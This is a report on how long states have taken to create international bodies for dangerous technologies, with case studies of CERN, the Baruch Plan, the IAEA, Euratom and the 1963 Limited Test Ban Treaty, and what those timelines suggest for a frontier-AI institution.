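# How long states take to create international bodies for dangerous technologies, and what that implies for AI

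## What counts as a new international body, and when the clock starts

Since 1945 states have tried many times to create international bodies for technologies that can cause mass harm, first for atomic energy and later for biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear tests. Some attempts produced a working institution within about four years, some took decades, and some produced nothing. This record offers some evidence of how soon states could create a body for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, if they wanted one.

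Any estimate of how long states take to create an international body depends a good deal on what counts as a body and which dates are used as the start and end.

In this report, an international body is a standing organization or secretariat that several states set up, with its own mandate and staff. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for governing AI, uses a broader definition. It includes formal organizations with a founding document, such as the World Health Organization, and small secretariats that support a single treaty, but also loose groups of states such as the G7 and G20. The G7 has no permanent staff, and leaders can start a group like it at one meeting, so counting such groups makes states look fast. It is safer to count informal arrangements separately, meaning standing groups of states with agreed rules but no treaty.

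Most of these technologies are dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. A nuclear reactor, for example, can produce electricity or plutonium for weapons. So states often want a body that can tell permitted uses from forbidden ones, which is harder to arrange than a ban.

### Four grades of power

Bodies also differ in how much control their members give up. Members give up the least to a forum, which brings governments or their experts together to share information and look for agreement. One example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments. A standard-setter, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), goes further and writes rules, which members apply through their own laws and officials.

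An inspectorate checks whether members keep the rules. This checking is called verification, and it can rely on declarations by the parties, inspections or sensors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does it for nuclear material through safeguards, which are accounting and inspection measures meant to detect diversion to other uses. An owner, at the top of the scale, is a body that holds or runs the technology itself. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, owns its accelerators but has no say over anyone else's. A stronger owner would hold every dangerous plant and let nobody else run one.

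This scale condenses a longer list of functions for AI, from building consensus to monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as computing power, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). The paper puts standard-setting and monitoring into one proposed organization. Separating them helps with questions of timing, because a government can accept a standard and still police itself, without letting foreign inspectors into its plants. A body can also sit on more than one rung. The IAEA, for example, carries out inspections and keeps a bank of nuclear fuel.

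Choosing a precedent can mean choosing a kind of body without saying so. Siegele, in *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order*, an article for *The Economist*, named ICAO, CERN and the IAEA as the preferred templates for an AI body. ICAO sets standards, CERN does research and the IAEA polices compliance, so the average of their founding times would not predict how long any one of these kinds of body would take to create.

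### From proposal to working institution

A treaty begins as a proposal, which may come from a government, a United Nations organ or a prominent private individual. If enough governments take it up, their delegates negotiate a text and then sign it. Signing is usually not the last step. When a treaty is subject to ratification, signing does not yet bind the state, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, but it shows willingness to continue and creates a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. Ratification is the formal consent to be bound, and governments generally use the time between signing and ratifying to win approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty needs.

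A treaty becomes binding when it enters into force, on conditions set out in its text. According to the United Nations handbook on the final clauses of treaties, a 1956 convention on slavery needed two parties, the statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty, and most treaties add a waiting period of between thirty days and twelve months. Some environmental and disarmament treaties also require particular kinds of state among the parties. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed 55 parties, including industrialized countries that accounted for at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The handbook says such clauses are meant to ensure that the states that matter most take part from the start, but that they normally delay entry into force.

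States often start work before a treaty is in force by setting up a preparatory commission, a temporary body that hires staff, drafts rules and plans budgets. This can save years, but it can also waste money if too few states ratify the treaty.

Six dates capture most of this history, and a fair comparison needs all of them for every case:

1. The trigger event, which made states treat a danger as urgent: a first use, a test, an accident.
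2. The first governmental proposal for a body.
3. The start of talks, when delegates with authority from their governments first meet to negotiate it.
4. Signature of the agreed text.
5. Entry into force.
6. First real work, when the body first does what states created it to do, whether that is an inspection, a standard or an experiment.

An informal arrangement has no treaty to sign or ratify, so the day its members agree on their rules must serve as both date four and date five.

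### CERN through all six dates

CERN is a good case to practise on because its founding records are complete. *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* (Kowarski, 1961) sets out the history and reprints the founding texts, with the dates on which each state signed and ratified. The physicist Lew Kowarski directed the group that planned the laboratory, so he was hardly a neutral observer, but readers can check his account against those texts and dates.

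The trigger is the hardest event to date, since there was no accident or explosion. Kowarski traces the need for new equipment to 1947, when a new accelerator in California began to yield discoveries. Over the next few years it became clear that no single European country would pay to keep up. Because this realization was gradual, the trigger can't be dated much more precisely than to a year.

The first proposal for CERN could be dated to December 1949 or June 1950. On 9 December 1949, at a cultural conference in Lausanne, Raoul Dautry, who ran France's atomic energy commission, read out a message from the physicist Louis de Broglie calling for a laboratory that several European states would fund together. CERN's *1954*, a short official history, calls this the "first official proposal". But the conference belonged to the European Movement, a campaign for European unity, and no government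 had tabled anything. The message also did not mention nuclear physics. Governments first took a position in June 1950, when the General Conference of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education and science, met in Florence and adopted a resolution from the American physicist Isidor Rabi. The resolution authorized UNESCO to help set up regional research laboratories, again without naming a field. June 1950 is the better date for a *governmental* proposal, though a strict reader could object that nobody had yet proposed CERN in particular.

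When formal talks opened in Paris in December 1951, delegates had a complete agenda and much of the substance was ready. Pierre Auger, UNESCO's director of natural sciences, had recruited physicists as personal consultants rather than national representatives, and from May 1951 they worked out which machines to build, in what order and at roughly what cost. Starting the clock at the Paris meeting leaves out that work.

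Eleven governments signed an interim agreement, which opened for signature on 15 February 1952. It needed only five states and contributions worth $100,000 to take effect. It did so in under three months, which Kowarski attributes to the small sums involved. The provisional council, in effect a preparatory commission, first met in May 1952. It had eighteen months to produce a permanent convention and finished on time. Delegates of nine countries signed the convention on 1 July 1953, according to CERN's archive. The signature pages show that Switzerland signed two weeks later, Denmark just before Christmas, and Norway on 31 December, the last day the convention was open for signature. Some accounts count all twelve as signing on 1 July.

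To enter into force, the convention needed ratification by at least seven states, including Switzerland, that together carried at least 75 per cent of the budget. Belgium became the seventh to ratify on 19 July 1954, but the seven carried only about 45 per cent. The convention did not enter into force until ten weeks later, when France and West Germany both ratified on 29 September. The drafters had been fairly careful to avoid giving any state except Switzerland, the host, a veto. If either France or Britain alone had stayed out, the remaining members would still have covered 76 per cent. By contrast, the 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, so each of them has a veto.

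The date of CERN's first real work depends on what one thinks CERN was for. Its theorists were training young physicists in Copenhagen well before the convention was in force. Excavation near Geneva began on 17 May 1954, four months before the organization legally existed, and by September CERN had a staff of 120. If the purpose was experiments on a shared machine, the date is 1 August 1957, when the smaller of its two accelerators came into operation. According to CERN's *Annual Report 1957*, scientists could do experimental research with a CERN machine from then on, although a later CERN history puts the first experiments in 1958. Engineers completed the larger accelerator, which had given the project its appeal, in November 1959.

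The table gives the intervals in years. It counts June 1950 and December 1951 from the middle of the month.

| Clock starts at | Provisional council meets (May 1952) | Signature (July 1953) | Entry into force (September 1954) | First accelerator runs (August 1957) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Broglie's message (December 1949) | 2.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 7.6 |
| UNESCO resolution (June 1950) | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 7.1 |
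| First intergovernmental talks (December 1951) | 0.4 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 5.6 |

CERN took either five months or more than seven and a half years to create, depending on which start and end dates are used. Published accounts disagree even about its founding year, which Siegele gives as 1952 and CERN as 1954. Roberts, a critic cited in *International AI Institutions*, points out that almost two decades of multilateral scientific assessments preceded the IPCC, so its creation looks quick only if the clock starts late. A forecast about AI should use the pair of dates that matches its wording. "A treaty in force by 2030" and "inspectors at work by 2030" are different forecasts, and at CERN nearly three years separated the legal event from the practical one.

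CERN was also a favourable case. Its founders chose high-energy physics because it was close enough to atomic energy to attract public money but did not involve the secrets of uranium fission. The convention ruled out military work. Eastern European governments did not answer the invitation to the 1951 talks, so the negotiators never had to settle anything between the two sides of the Cold War. Kowarski attributed the speed to a sharply defined goal, the involvement of scientists at every stage of planning, and a cheap first phase that ran while the legal work continued. A body for AI could perhaps copy all of that, but it could not easily choose a subject that avoids the dangerous part of the technology.

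### Base rates, and the attempts that left no trace

One case cannot support a forecast, so forecasters usually turn to a base rate, which is how often, or how fast, something has happened in past cases of the same kind. There is no neutral way to pick the set of comparable cases, called the reference class. A narrow class, such as inspectorates that rival powers accepted for a military technology, contains only a handful of cases, while a wide one contains more but mixes aviation standards with warheads. *International AI Institutions* also warns that analogies with organizations founded decades ago often underestimate how much has changed, since states now tend to extend existing rules or adapt existing institutions before they build new ones. That is a fair reason to trust the early cases less, but dropping them would remove the IAEA, the precedent people most want to use.

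A count must also include attempts that are still unfinished, which statisticians call censored cases. Counting them as failures would understate how often states succeed, and leaving them out would overstate it. Nobody knows how long these attempts will take, but each has a known minimum, for instance that a negotiation has lasted at least three years.

The main mistake, though, is to count only the organizations that exist, which is easy to do because failed attempts usually leave no headquarters or website. Suppose that states try ten times to create a body. Four bodies are at work within five years, two more take twenty years, three attempts collapse, and one is still in talks after three years. Someone who counts only the six existing bodies would see that four were at work within five years and put the chance of success in that time at about 67 per cent. The actual share is 40 per cent,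 or 50 per cent if the remaining talks produce a working body within the next two years.

Lists of institutional models for AI tend to leave out failed attempts, because their purpose is to show what an institution could look like. Nearly all the precedents that Ho and colleagues cite are working organizations, such as the IPCC, ICAO, the IAEA and CERN. The exception is the Atomic Development Authority, a proposed owner of dangerous technology that governments discussed after the Second World War but never created. It belongs on the list as a design, but it matters even more for calculating a base rate, because any catalogue of existing bodies would omit it.

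The choice of starting date can reintroduce the same error. Counting from signature includes only texts that states agreed on, and counting from the start of formal talks leaves out every proposal that never got that far. Counting from the first governmental proposal includes more of the failures, though the dates are less precise, as the Florence resolution shows. It still leaves out ideas that no government took up.

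## Atomic energy, 1945 to 1957: a failed plan and then the IAEA

After the Second World War, states tried twice to create an international body for atomic energy. In 1946 the United States proposed one that would own the dangerous parts of the industry everywhere, and the Soviet Union refused. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a much weaker one, which became the IAEA in July 1957. The technology and the chief rivals were the same both times, so these two attempts are about as close to a controlled comparison as this history offers. One large difference is that the Soviet Union did not yet have the bomb when the first attempt began, but had it by the start of the second.

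### From Hiroshima to a United Nations commission

The trigger event came on 6 August 1945, when an American aircraft dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime research, had already argued in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They thought only an international agreement could prevent secret research and surprise attack. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, so their estimate was close.

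Governments moved fast at first. On 15 November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada proposed a UN commission on atomic energy. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joined his American and British counterparts in backing the idea on 27 December, and the General Assembly created the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946, ten weeks after the first proposal. But the commission was only a place to negotiate. Under its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Commission to Deal with the Problems Raised*, its twelve members sent reports and recommendations to the Security Council. Its creation within six months of Hiroshima therefore shouldn't be counted as the creation of the body that states were trying to set up.

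### What the authority would have owned

In January 1946 the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a position. Five consultants did most of the work. David Lilienthal, the head of a federal power agency, chaired the group, which included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The consultants took less than ten weeks to finish *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

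The consultants were convinced that inspection alone would fail. A uranium mine looks much the same whether its owner wants electricity or bombs, so inspectors in national plants would have to work out what the operators intended. A pure inspection agency would also struggle to attract people who understood the latest technology. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority with a legal monopoly on the dangerous work. If only the Authority could legally mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, regardless of motive. They also thought that a secret programme running from mine to bomb would be too large to hide.

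In the chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* reproduced by the Atomic Archive, the authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. It would run the mines, refineries and stockpiles, and all plants like those at Hanford and Oak Ridge, where the United States made plutonium and enriched uranium for its bombs. It would do its own research on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to learn of any new danger. States and companies could run research reactors, and later power reactors, under licence. The authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, treated to make it hard to use in a bomb. Formal inspection would be light, because the authority's geologists and engineers would be visiting most of the relevant places anyway.

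The consultants left much of this unfinished. They listed open questions, such as how to compensate mine owners, which mines to work, and how to spread plants around the world so that no country would gain a decisive advantage by seizing the ones on its territory. They considered these problems manageable, but each would still have needed a negotiation, so a treaty would probably have taken years even with a willing Soviet Union.

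Denaturing soon looked doubtful as well. Less than two weeks after the report came out, a State Department press statement, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), announced that General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, had called its leading scientists together to assess how much safety denaturing offered. By June the American delegate was telling the UN that the public had overestimated its safety value. The line between licensed and forbidden work depended partly on denaturing, so if that line could move, states would be agreeing to a monopoly without knowing its limits.

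### Sequence, veto and punishment

That delegate was Bernard Baruch, a financier and adviser to several presidents. He presented the American plan on 14 June 1946, seven months after the three-power declaration. He kept the authority, its monopoly and its licences, but put much more weight on punishment. He wanted states to fix penalties in advance for offences such as possessing a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the authority's plants. The Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) has the full text of his speech.

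The difficulty was that the Security Council could punish a state only if all five great powers agreed, so any of the five could veto its own punishment. Baruch wanted to remove the veto in such cases. He argued that there would be no time for debate, because a state that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. According to Time, delegates received the speech warmly but in private called the veto clause "unrealistic".

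Five days later the Soviet delegate proposed a different treaty. His *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) would have banned atomic weapons. States would have had to destroy their stocks within three months of ratification, and the Security Council would have kept its veto over any system of control, according to an American government chronology posted online by ICAAD, a human rights group.

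The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether disarmament or international control should come first. Baruch offered to stop making bombs and dispose of the existing ones once an adequate control system was working. Until then the United States would keep its weapons, while the Soviet Union admitted foreign surveyors and gave up its own bomb programme. Under Andrei Gromyko's plan, the United States would destroy its weapons before anyone could check what Soviet laboratories were doing. Either order left one side exposed for a period, and neither trusted the other enough to accept that. Technical knowledge made this worse, because a government cannot take back a secret once it has shared it. Baruch proposed to release American knowledge in steps, most of it only after ratification.

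The gap between the American and Soviet positions on inspection narrowed during the year. In July Gromyko told a closed committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway uses Stalin's cables to trace how the Soviet position then changed. On 12 October Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that its position was weak because it appeared to oppose verification altogether. Just over two weeks later Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary, and on 9 November he approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system.

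The commission voted on 30 December 1946, thirteen and a half months after the first proposal. Ten members approved a report based on the American principles, none opposed it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Gromyko had by then accepted that inspectors could decide routine matters by majority. Kihss (1946), who covered the vote for the *New York Herald Tribune* in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, described the veto over punishment as the only major disagreement left. This was probably too hopeful, because he also reported that Gromyko had repeated his demand for an early ban that morning, while the majority wanted the ban inside the full control treaty. The dispute over sequence was therefore still open.

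The vote did not settle the matter, because the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. According to the history on OSTI, the US Department of Energy's document service, the plan had effectively failed by early 1947, though token debate continued into 1948. The Soviet test of August 1949 removed much of the plan's purpose. According to the chronology from ICAAD, the Western powers were still offering the majority plan in November 1951 as a basis for control unless someone devised a better one, and the Soviet Union again responded by proposing a ban. On 11 January 1952 the General Assembly dissolved the commission and gave its task to a new Disarmament Commission, according to the resolution reprinted in the United Nations' *Political and Security Questions*.

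The first attempt formally lasted 74 months from proposal to dissolution, but it had effectively ended after about 14. Someone counting cases in 1948 would have had to list it as still open, although hardly anyone involved expected it to succeed.

### Could the Baruch Plan have succeeded?

Historians disagree about whether any version of the plan had a real chance, and Holloway's evidence supports those who think none did. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, before the UN talks began. He followed the talks closely, but Holloway does not think this shows that he considered an agreement possible or even desirable. A reasoned counter-proposal was useful to him anyway, since it denied the United States political credit for its monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman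 would not give up the American one.

Other historians put more of the blame on Washington. Barton Bernstein argued in the 1970s that neither government was prepared to take the risks the other required. Critics of Baruch add that his veto clause gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse. Some evidence supports this, since even friendly delegates thought the clause was unrealistic and the Soviet position on inspection shifted in the autumn.

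But that evidence suggests only that a milder plan might have got further in the commission, not that Stalin would have stopped his programme, as any version of international ownership required. Gromyko gave his recollection late and was defending his own side's record, but the crash programme itself is not in doubt. A deal looks unlikely with or without the veto clause. It is harder to say whether Stalin would have accepted a modest inspectorate that left plants in national hands, because the Americans never offered one.

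### Atoms for Peace and the Soviet change of mind

On 8 December 1953, almost seven years after the vote, Eisenhower gave a speech to the General Assembly called "Atomic Power for Peace". He proposed that the governments with nuclear material contribute some of it to an international agency. The agency would store, guard and distribute the material for peaceful uses, above all for electricity in poor regions. One advantage he cited was that states could begin without a complete system of worldwide inspection, and he did not mention safeguards explicitly, according to the State Department's internal *History of IAEA Negotiations* (1956).

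The Soviet Union at first returned to the earlier dispute over banning nuclear weapons. It asked that every second meeting deal with a ban, and on 27 April 1954 Molotov insisted that states accept one before any talks on peaceful uses. He also raised the sound technical objection that reactors that generate electricity also produce weapon material, so an agency that spread reactors would add to the world's supply of it. The Americans replied that safeguards could prevent diversion. This brought inspection back into the plan, which Eisenhower had recommended partly because it needed so little inspection.

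In the summer of 1954 American officials decided to go ahead without the Soviet Union if necessary, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles announced this to the General Assembly in September. Soviet resistance then weakened in steps. In late November Moscow accepted that talks on peaceful uses did not have to wait for a ban. In July 1955 it offered to join the negotiations and to contribute 50 kilograms of fissile material. On 1 October it accepted the Western draft as a basis for the agency's statute, and on 14 November 1955, 23 months after Eisenhower's speech, its delegates met with the drafting group.

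It is not clear why Moscow changed its mind. State Department officials thought a week of technical talks on safeguards in Geneva in August 1955 might have helped. Isidor Rabi, the physicist behind the UNESCO resolution that preceded CERN, led the American side and reported that the Soviet experts showed no special enthusiasm for the agency, but no sign of staying out. Stalin's death in March 1953 presumably mattered too. The prospect of an agency that would provide nuclear help around the world with no Soviet seat on its board probably did as well.

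### Eight drafters, then twelve, then eighty-two

The Americans had begun with their closest nuclear partners, Britain and Canada, then added France and four states with uranium: Belgium, South Africa, Australia and Portugal. Some officials wanted to add Brazil and India, because the group had no members from Latin America and, apart from South Africa and Australia, none from Africa or Asia. Others thought eight was already a lot for drafting. The group stayed at eight for the time being, and Britain, Canada and the United States did the first drafting.

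The chief American negotiator, Morehead Patterson, kept the constitution general so that states could agree on it quickly. He left the agency to settle matters such as the location of its headquarters later. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein 1957), written by two Americans who worked on the negotiations, gives 29 March 1955 as the date of the first draft that went to all eight states. On 22 August the eight sent a revised draft to all 84 members of the UN and its specialized agencies.

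The eight governments had hoped other countries would send comments and then sign up. At the General Assembly that autumn, many governments objected that they were getting too little say, so the eight promised a full conference and invited the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil to help redraft the text before it. The twelve worked in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956, over eighteen sessions according to the National Security Archive. All twelve voted for the result, though four, including the Soviet Union and India, kept reservations about particular clauses.

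The conference in New York that autumn lasted more than a month. All 82 states that attended supported the final text, and 70 signed it on 26 October 1956, nearly 35 months after Eisenhower's speech.

The hardest arguments were about who would run the agency. The drafters had given most of the power to a small Board of Governors, on which the states that supplied material were guaranteed seats. Countries that expected to receive help wanted more power for the General Conference, where every member has a vote. Delegates adopted about half the amendments put to a vote, including one that gave the General Conference a say in appointing the director general. A Polish proposal to let the General Conference set the agency's general policy failed by 37 votes to 24.

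These divisions did not follow Cold War lines. Roehrlich (2016), in *The Cold War, the developing world, and the creation of the IAEA*, found that American and Soviet negotiators at times understood each other strikingly well, while the uranium producers and the future recipients of aid often behaved as rival blocs. Many developing countries feared what some of them called "atomic colonialism".

The statute created a preparatory commission of the twelve drafters and six other states. The commission came into being on the day of signature, according to the annex reprinted in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1974). The draft of August 1955 required eight ratifications for the statute to enter into force, including three from among the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. The final text raised the total to eighteen and kept the condition about the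 five. As with CERN, no single large state could block the statute. It entered into force on 29 July 1957, nine months after signature.

### Why the second attempt worked

Most of the IAEA's future members had neither uranium nor nuclear expertise, and Bechhoefer and Stein expected them to receive far more than they gave. That helps to explain why so many signed. It does not fully explain why the first attempt failed, because the authority proposed in 1946 would also have promoted peaceful uses. But the 1946 plan required much more of states, which would have had to hand over their mines and plants. Under the 1956 terms, governments that wanted help had to accept safeguards on the projects that the agency supported, and those that wanted no help had to accept very little.

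The weaker mandate was probably the main reason for success. The agency had to ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody used its assistance for military purposes. The nuclear powers did not intend to ask for assistance, so they had little to fear from its inspectors. Bechhoefer and Stein thought that safeguards might delay or prevent new weapons programmes, but expected little or no effect on the three existing arsenals. Even the bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had stressed came to little at first. The University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History* lists custody of such material among the roles that negotiators discussed but the agency received only in part or not at all.

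The disputes of 1946 mostly disappeared because less was at stake. No state was giving up weapons, so the question of who would go first did not arise. The agency could withdraw its own help from a violator, but any further punishment was, and still is, left to the Security Council, where the veto applies. This is roughly what Gromyko had wanted. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a study of security agreements for lessons about AI, points out that the IAEA can inspect and report but cannot itself act against a violator.

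Bechhoefer and Stein also credited the drafting method and recommended it for future treaties. A small but representative group writes the text, and a wide conference can then change it only if two-thirds of the members demand it. Bechhoefer and Stein had a stake in praising the method, and the group's small size cannot be the whole explanation, since the failed commission of 1946 also had twelve members, including both rivals.

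A better explanation is that the eight states could have created the IAEA without the Soviet Union, because an agency that distributed reactors and fuel could have worked with Western members alone. The authority proposed in 1946 was meant to own all the world's uranium, so it needed Soviet membership, and a Soviet refusal was enough to stop it. A refusal in 1955 would mostly have kept the Soviet Union out of an agency that others were going to create anyway.

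The IAEA succeeded where the earlier plan failed partly because the Soviet Union had its own bomb by 1953 and could join an agency for peaceful uses without giving it up. The IAEA also had a weaker mandate. Because both things changed between the two attempts, we cannot tell from them how much each contributed to the success.

### Four years or twelve

The University of Vienna's *The Creation of the IAEA* describes the agency as the product of "only four years of negotiations" and an incredible feat for a divided world. Bechhoefer (1959), in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, wrote that the most significant thing about the talks was that they succeeded. However, the agency was created twelve years after Hiroshima. The table gives the intervals to the nearest month.

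| Clock starts at | Signature (26 October 1956) | Entry into force (29 July 1957) |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima (6 August 1945) | 135 | 144 |
| Three-power declaration (15 November 1945) | 131 | 140 |
| Eisenhower's speech (8 December 1953) | 35 | 44 |
| First draft to all eight states (29 March 1955) | 19 | 28 |
| Twelve-state drafting talks (27 February 1956) | 8 | 17 |

The 44 months from the speech measure how long governments needed once a leading power had proposed something its rival could accept. They exclude the search for such a proposal, which took more than eight years. The 144 months from Hiroshima measure the delay between an obvious danger and a working legal body of any kind, including the failed plan and almost two years after the commission's dissolution when nobody had a new plan for an agency. Even the longer figure understates the delay relative to the original goal, because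 the planners of 1946 wanted to take atomic weapons out of national hands, and no international body has ever done that.

The choice also changes the count. Counted as two attempts, this history contains one failure and one success that took under four years. Counted as a single effort that began with the declaration of November 1945, it contains one success that took almost twelve years, and no success within five years. The Vienna historians omit the failure when they write that the world did not see the need for nuclear institutions until 1953.

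The 44-month interval is useful for forecasting only once a major power has made a modest proposal that its rivals might accept. If governments have recognized a danger but not yet found such a proposal, the longer interval is the closer match. Both intervals end before the agency's first inspection, in the 1960s.

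## Nuclear limits and inspections, 1955 to 1972

When the IAEA's statute entered into force in July 1957, the agency had authority to run inspections but no inspectors or inspection rules. It carried out its first inspection in 1962, about five years later and more than eight years after Eisenhower's speech. The agency took almost another decade to get a system that covered all the nuclear material in a country, and that system had a serious gap that states only began to close in the 1990s.

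### Writing the first rules

Fischer, who helped negotiate the agency's statute and then worked there until 1981, gives the fullest account of the early years in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. According to him, the preparatory commission barely mentioned safeguards in its plan for the agency's first years, because the West, the Soviet Union and several leading developing countries disagreed so widely about them. In June 1958 India proposed, with Soviet support, that the agency put off setting up a safeguards division. The Board of Governors rejected this by 17 votes to 6, and the next month the director general, Sterling Cole, hired the division's first member.

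Japan gave the division its first case. Canada was supplying uranium for a Japanese research reactor, and the two governments asked for IAEA safeguards on it, partly to prompt the agency to act. The Board argued for several days before it approved one-off rules for the reactor in January 1959. Repeating that argument for every shipment was impractical, so the agency's staff drafted general rules. The draft went to the Board, to a group of experts, back to the Board and on to the General Conference, where 19 states voted against even taking note of it. The Board finally approved the rules on 31 January 1961. They applied only to reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, mostly research reactors.

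In June 1961 the Board approved a second document, on how inspectors should behave. A government could refuse any inspector, choose the inspector's route and send its own officials along. It would get at least a week's notice of each visit, including the inspector's name. Fischer recalls that the idea of foreign inspectors shocked many governments. The nuclear powers and most of industrial Europe were exempt, which made inspections harder for other governments to accept.

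In the first inspection, inspectors checked the design of a small research reactor in Norway. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) reports that the agency began applying its rules in Japan, Finland, the Congo and the United States the same year. Fischer also mentions new agreements with Pakistan and Yugoslavia. The two accounts suggest that safeguards had reached at least seven countries by the end of 1962, though they usually covered only one or a few reactors in each.

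### Euratom was faster, and slowed the IAEA down

Six Western European states had meanwhile created their own inspectorate. The foreign ministers of France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg met at Messina in June 1955 and agreed to explore a joint organization for atomic energy. Their governments signed the treaty creating Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, on 25 March 1957, and it entered into force on 1 January 1958. Euratom took 31 months to go from proposal to legal existence, 13 fewer than the IAEA. Fischer says that Euratom was already applying a comprehensive safeguards system in 1958, when the IAEA had none. But the six were close partners who already ran a common authority for coal and steel, so Euratom's speed is weak evidence of how fast rivals can agree.

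It also made the IAEA's work harder. In 1958 the United States negotiated a large programme of nuclear cooperation with Euratom and agreed to let Euratom do the inspecting. Cole protested to Eisenhower, and the American member of the IAEA's Board cabled Washington that "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". But Eisenhower and the State Department thought it more important to strengthen Western European institutions and tie West Germany to them. The agreement took effect in February 1959 and kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe for almost two decades.

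West Germany was the country the Soviet Union distrusted most, and the Soviets could no longer expect IAEA inspectors in its plants. Fischer argues that this removed their incentive to help build the safeguards system, so they sided with India and the other critics. A regional body that forms quickly can therefore delay a global one if it covers the country that a rival most wants inspected.

### The Soviet change of mind in 1963

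In June 1963 the Soviet Union voted to extend the rules to reactors of any size. Its ambassador told a startled Board that his government had always considered safeguards the agency's most important task. The work then went much faster: a committee rewrote the whole system within about a year, and the Board adopted the new version unanimously in 1965. The Board added rules for reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, in 1966, and for fuel fabrication plants in 1968. The agency had safeguards agreements with 11 states in June 1964, and by June 1970 the Board had approved agreements with 32.

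Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French official who had taken part in the statute talks, attributed the Soviet change of position mainly to the thaw that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. Fischer thinks the underlying reason was West Germany's growing nuclear programme, which Moscow now hoped stronger safeguards might one day cover. He adds that the Soviet Union had helped China towards a bomb before the two countries fell out. These explanations are compatible, but Moscow had worried about West Germany for years, so that worry better explains why it wanted safeguards than why it changed its vote in June 1963, a month before it also settled the dispute over nuclear tests.

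### Ten days in Moscow

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is the best-known example of fast arms control. The Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* traces the idea of a test ban to May 1955, when the Soviet Union included an end to nuclear tests in its disarmament proposals at the UN. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in the autumn of 1958 and stopped testing while they negotiated.

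The talks soon stalled over verification. Other countries can usually detect an explosion in the atmosphere from its radioactive debris, but an underground one can look like a small earthquake. The United States therefore wanted frequent on-site inspections, according to EBSCO's *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty*. As in 1946, the Soviet Union wanted to agree on the ban first and on verification afterwards. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* reports that the talks made little progress and then collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May 1960. They resumed in the spring of 1961 under President Kennedy and stalled again.

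Kennedy put more effort into limiting tests immediately after the missile crisis, according to the historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Khrushchev made the decisive concession in July 1963, when he signalled that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. The Western powers had long favoured this as an alternative to a full ban, according to ADST (2016), an oral history project on American diplomacy. The three governments met in Moscow on 15 July, initialled a text on 25 July and signed it on 5 August. The US Senate approved the treaty on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October.

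Negotiators reached agreement this quickly by leaving out underground tests, the hardest issue. The treaty bans only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, so it did not need the on-site inspections that worried the Kremlin, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. The nuclear powers went on testing underground, and a treaty banning all tests was not ready for signature until 1996.

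The Moscow treaty also created no organization, so neither the ten days nor the eight years can count as time taken to create an international body. It does show how quickly rivals can sign a limited ban, although the ten days cover only the last step of the work.

| Clock starts at | Months to signature (5 August 1963) |
|---|---|
| Soviet proposal at the UN (May 1955) | 99 |
| Three-power talks (autumn 1958) | 57 |
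| End of the Cuban Missile Crisis (28 October 1962) | 9 |
| Moscow meeting (15 July 1963) | less than 1 |

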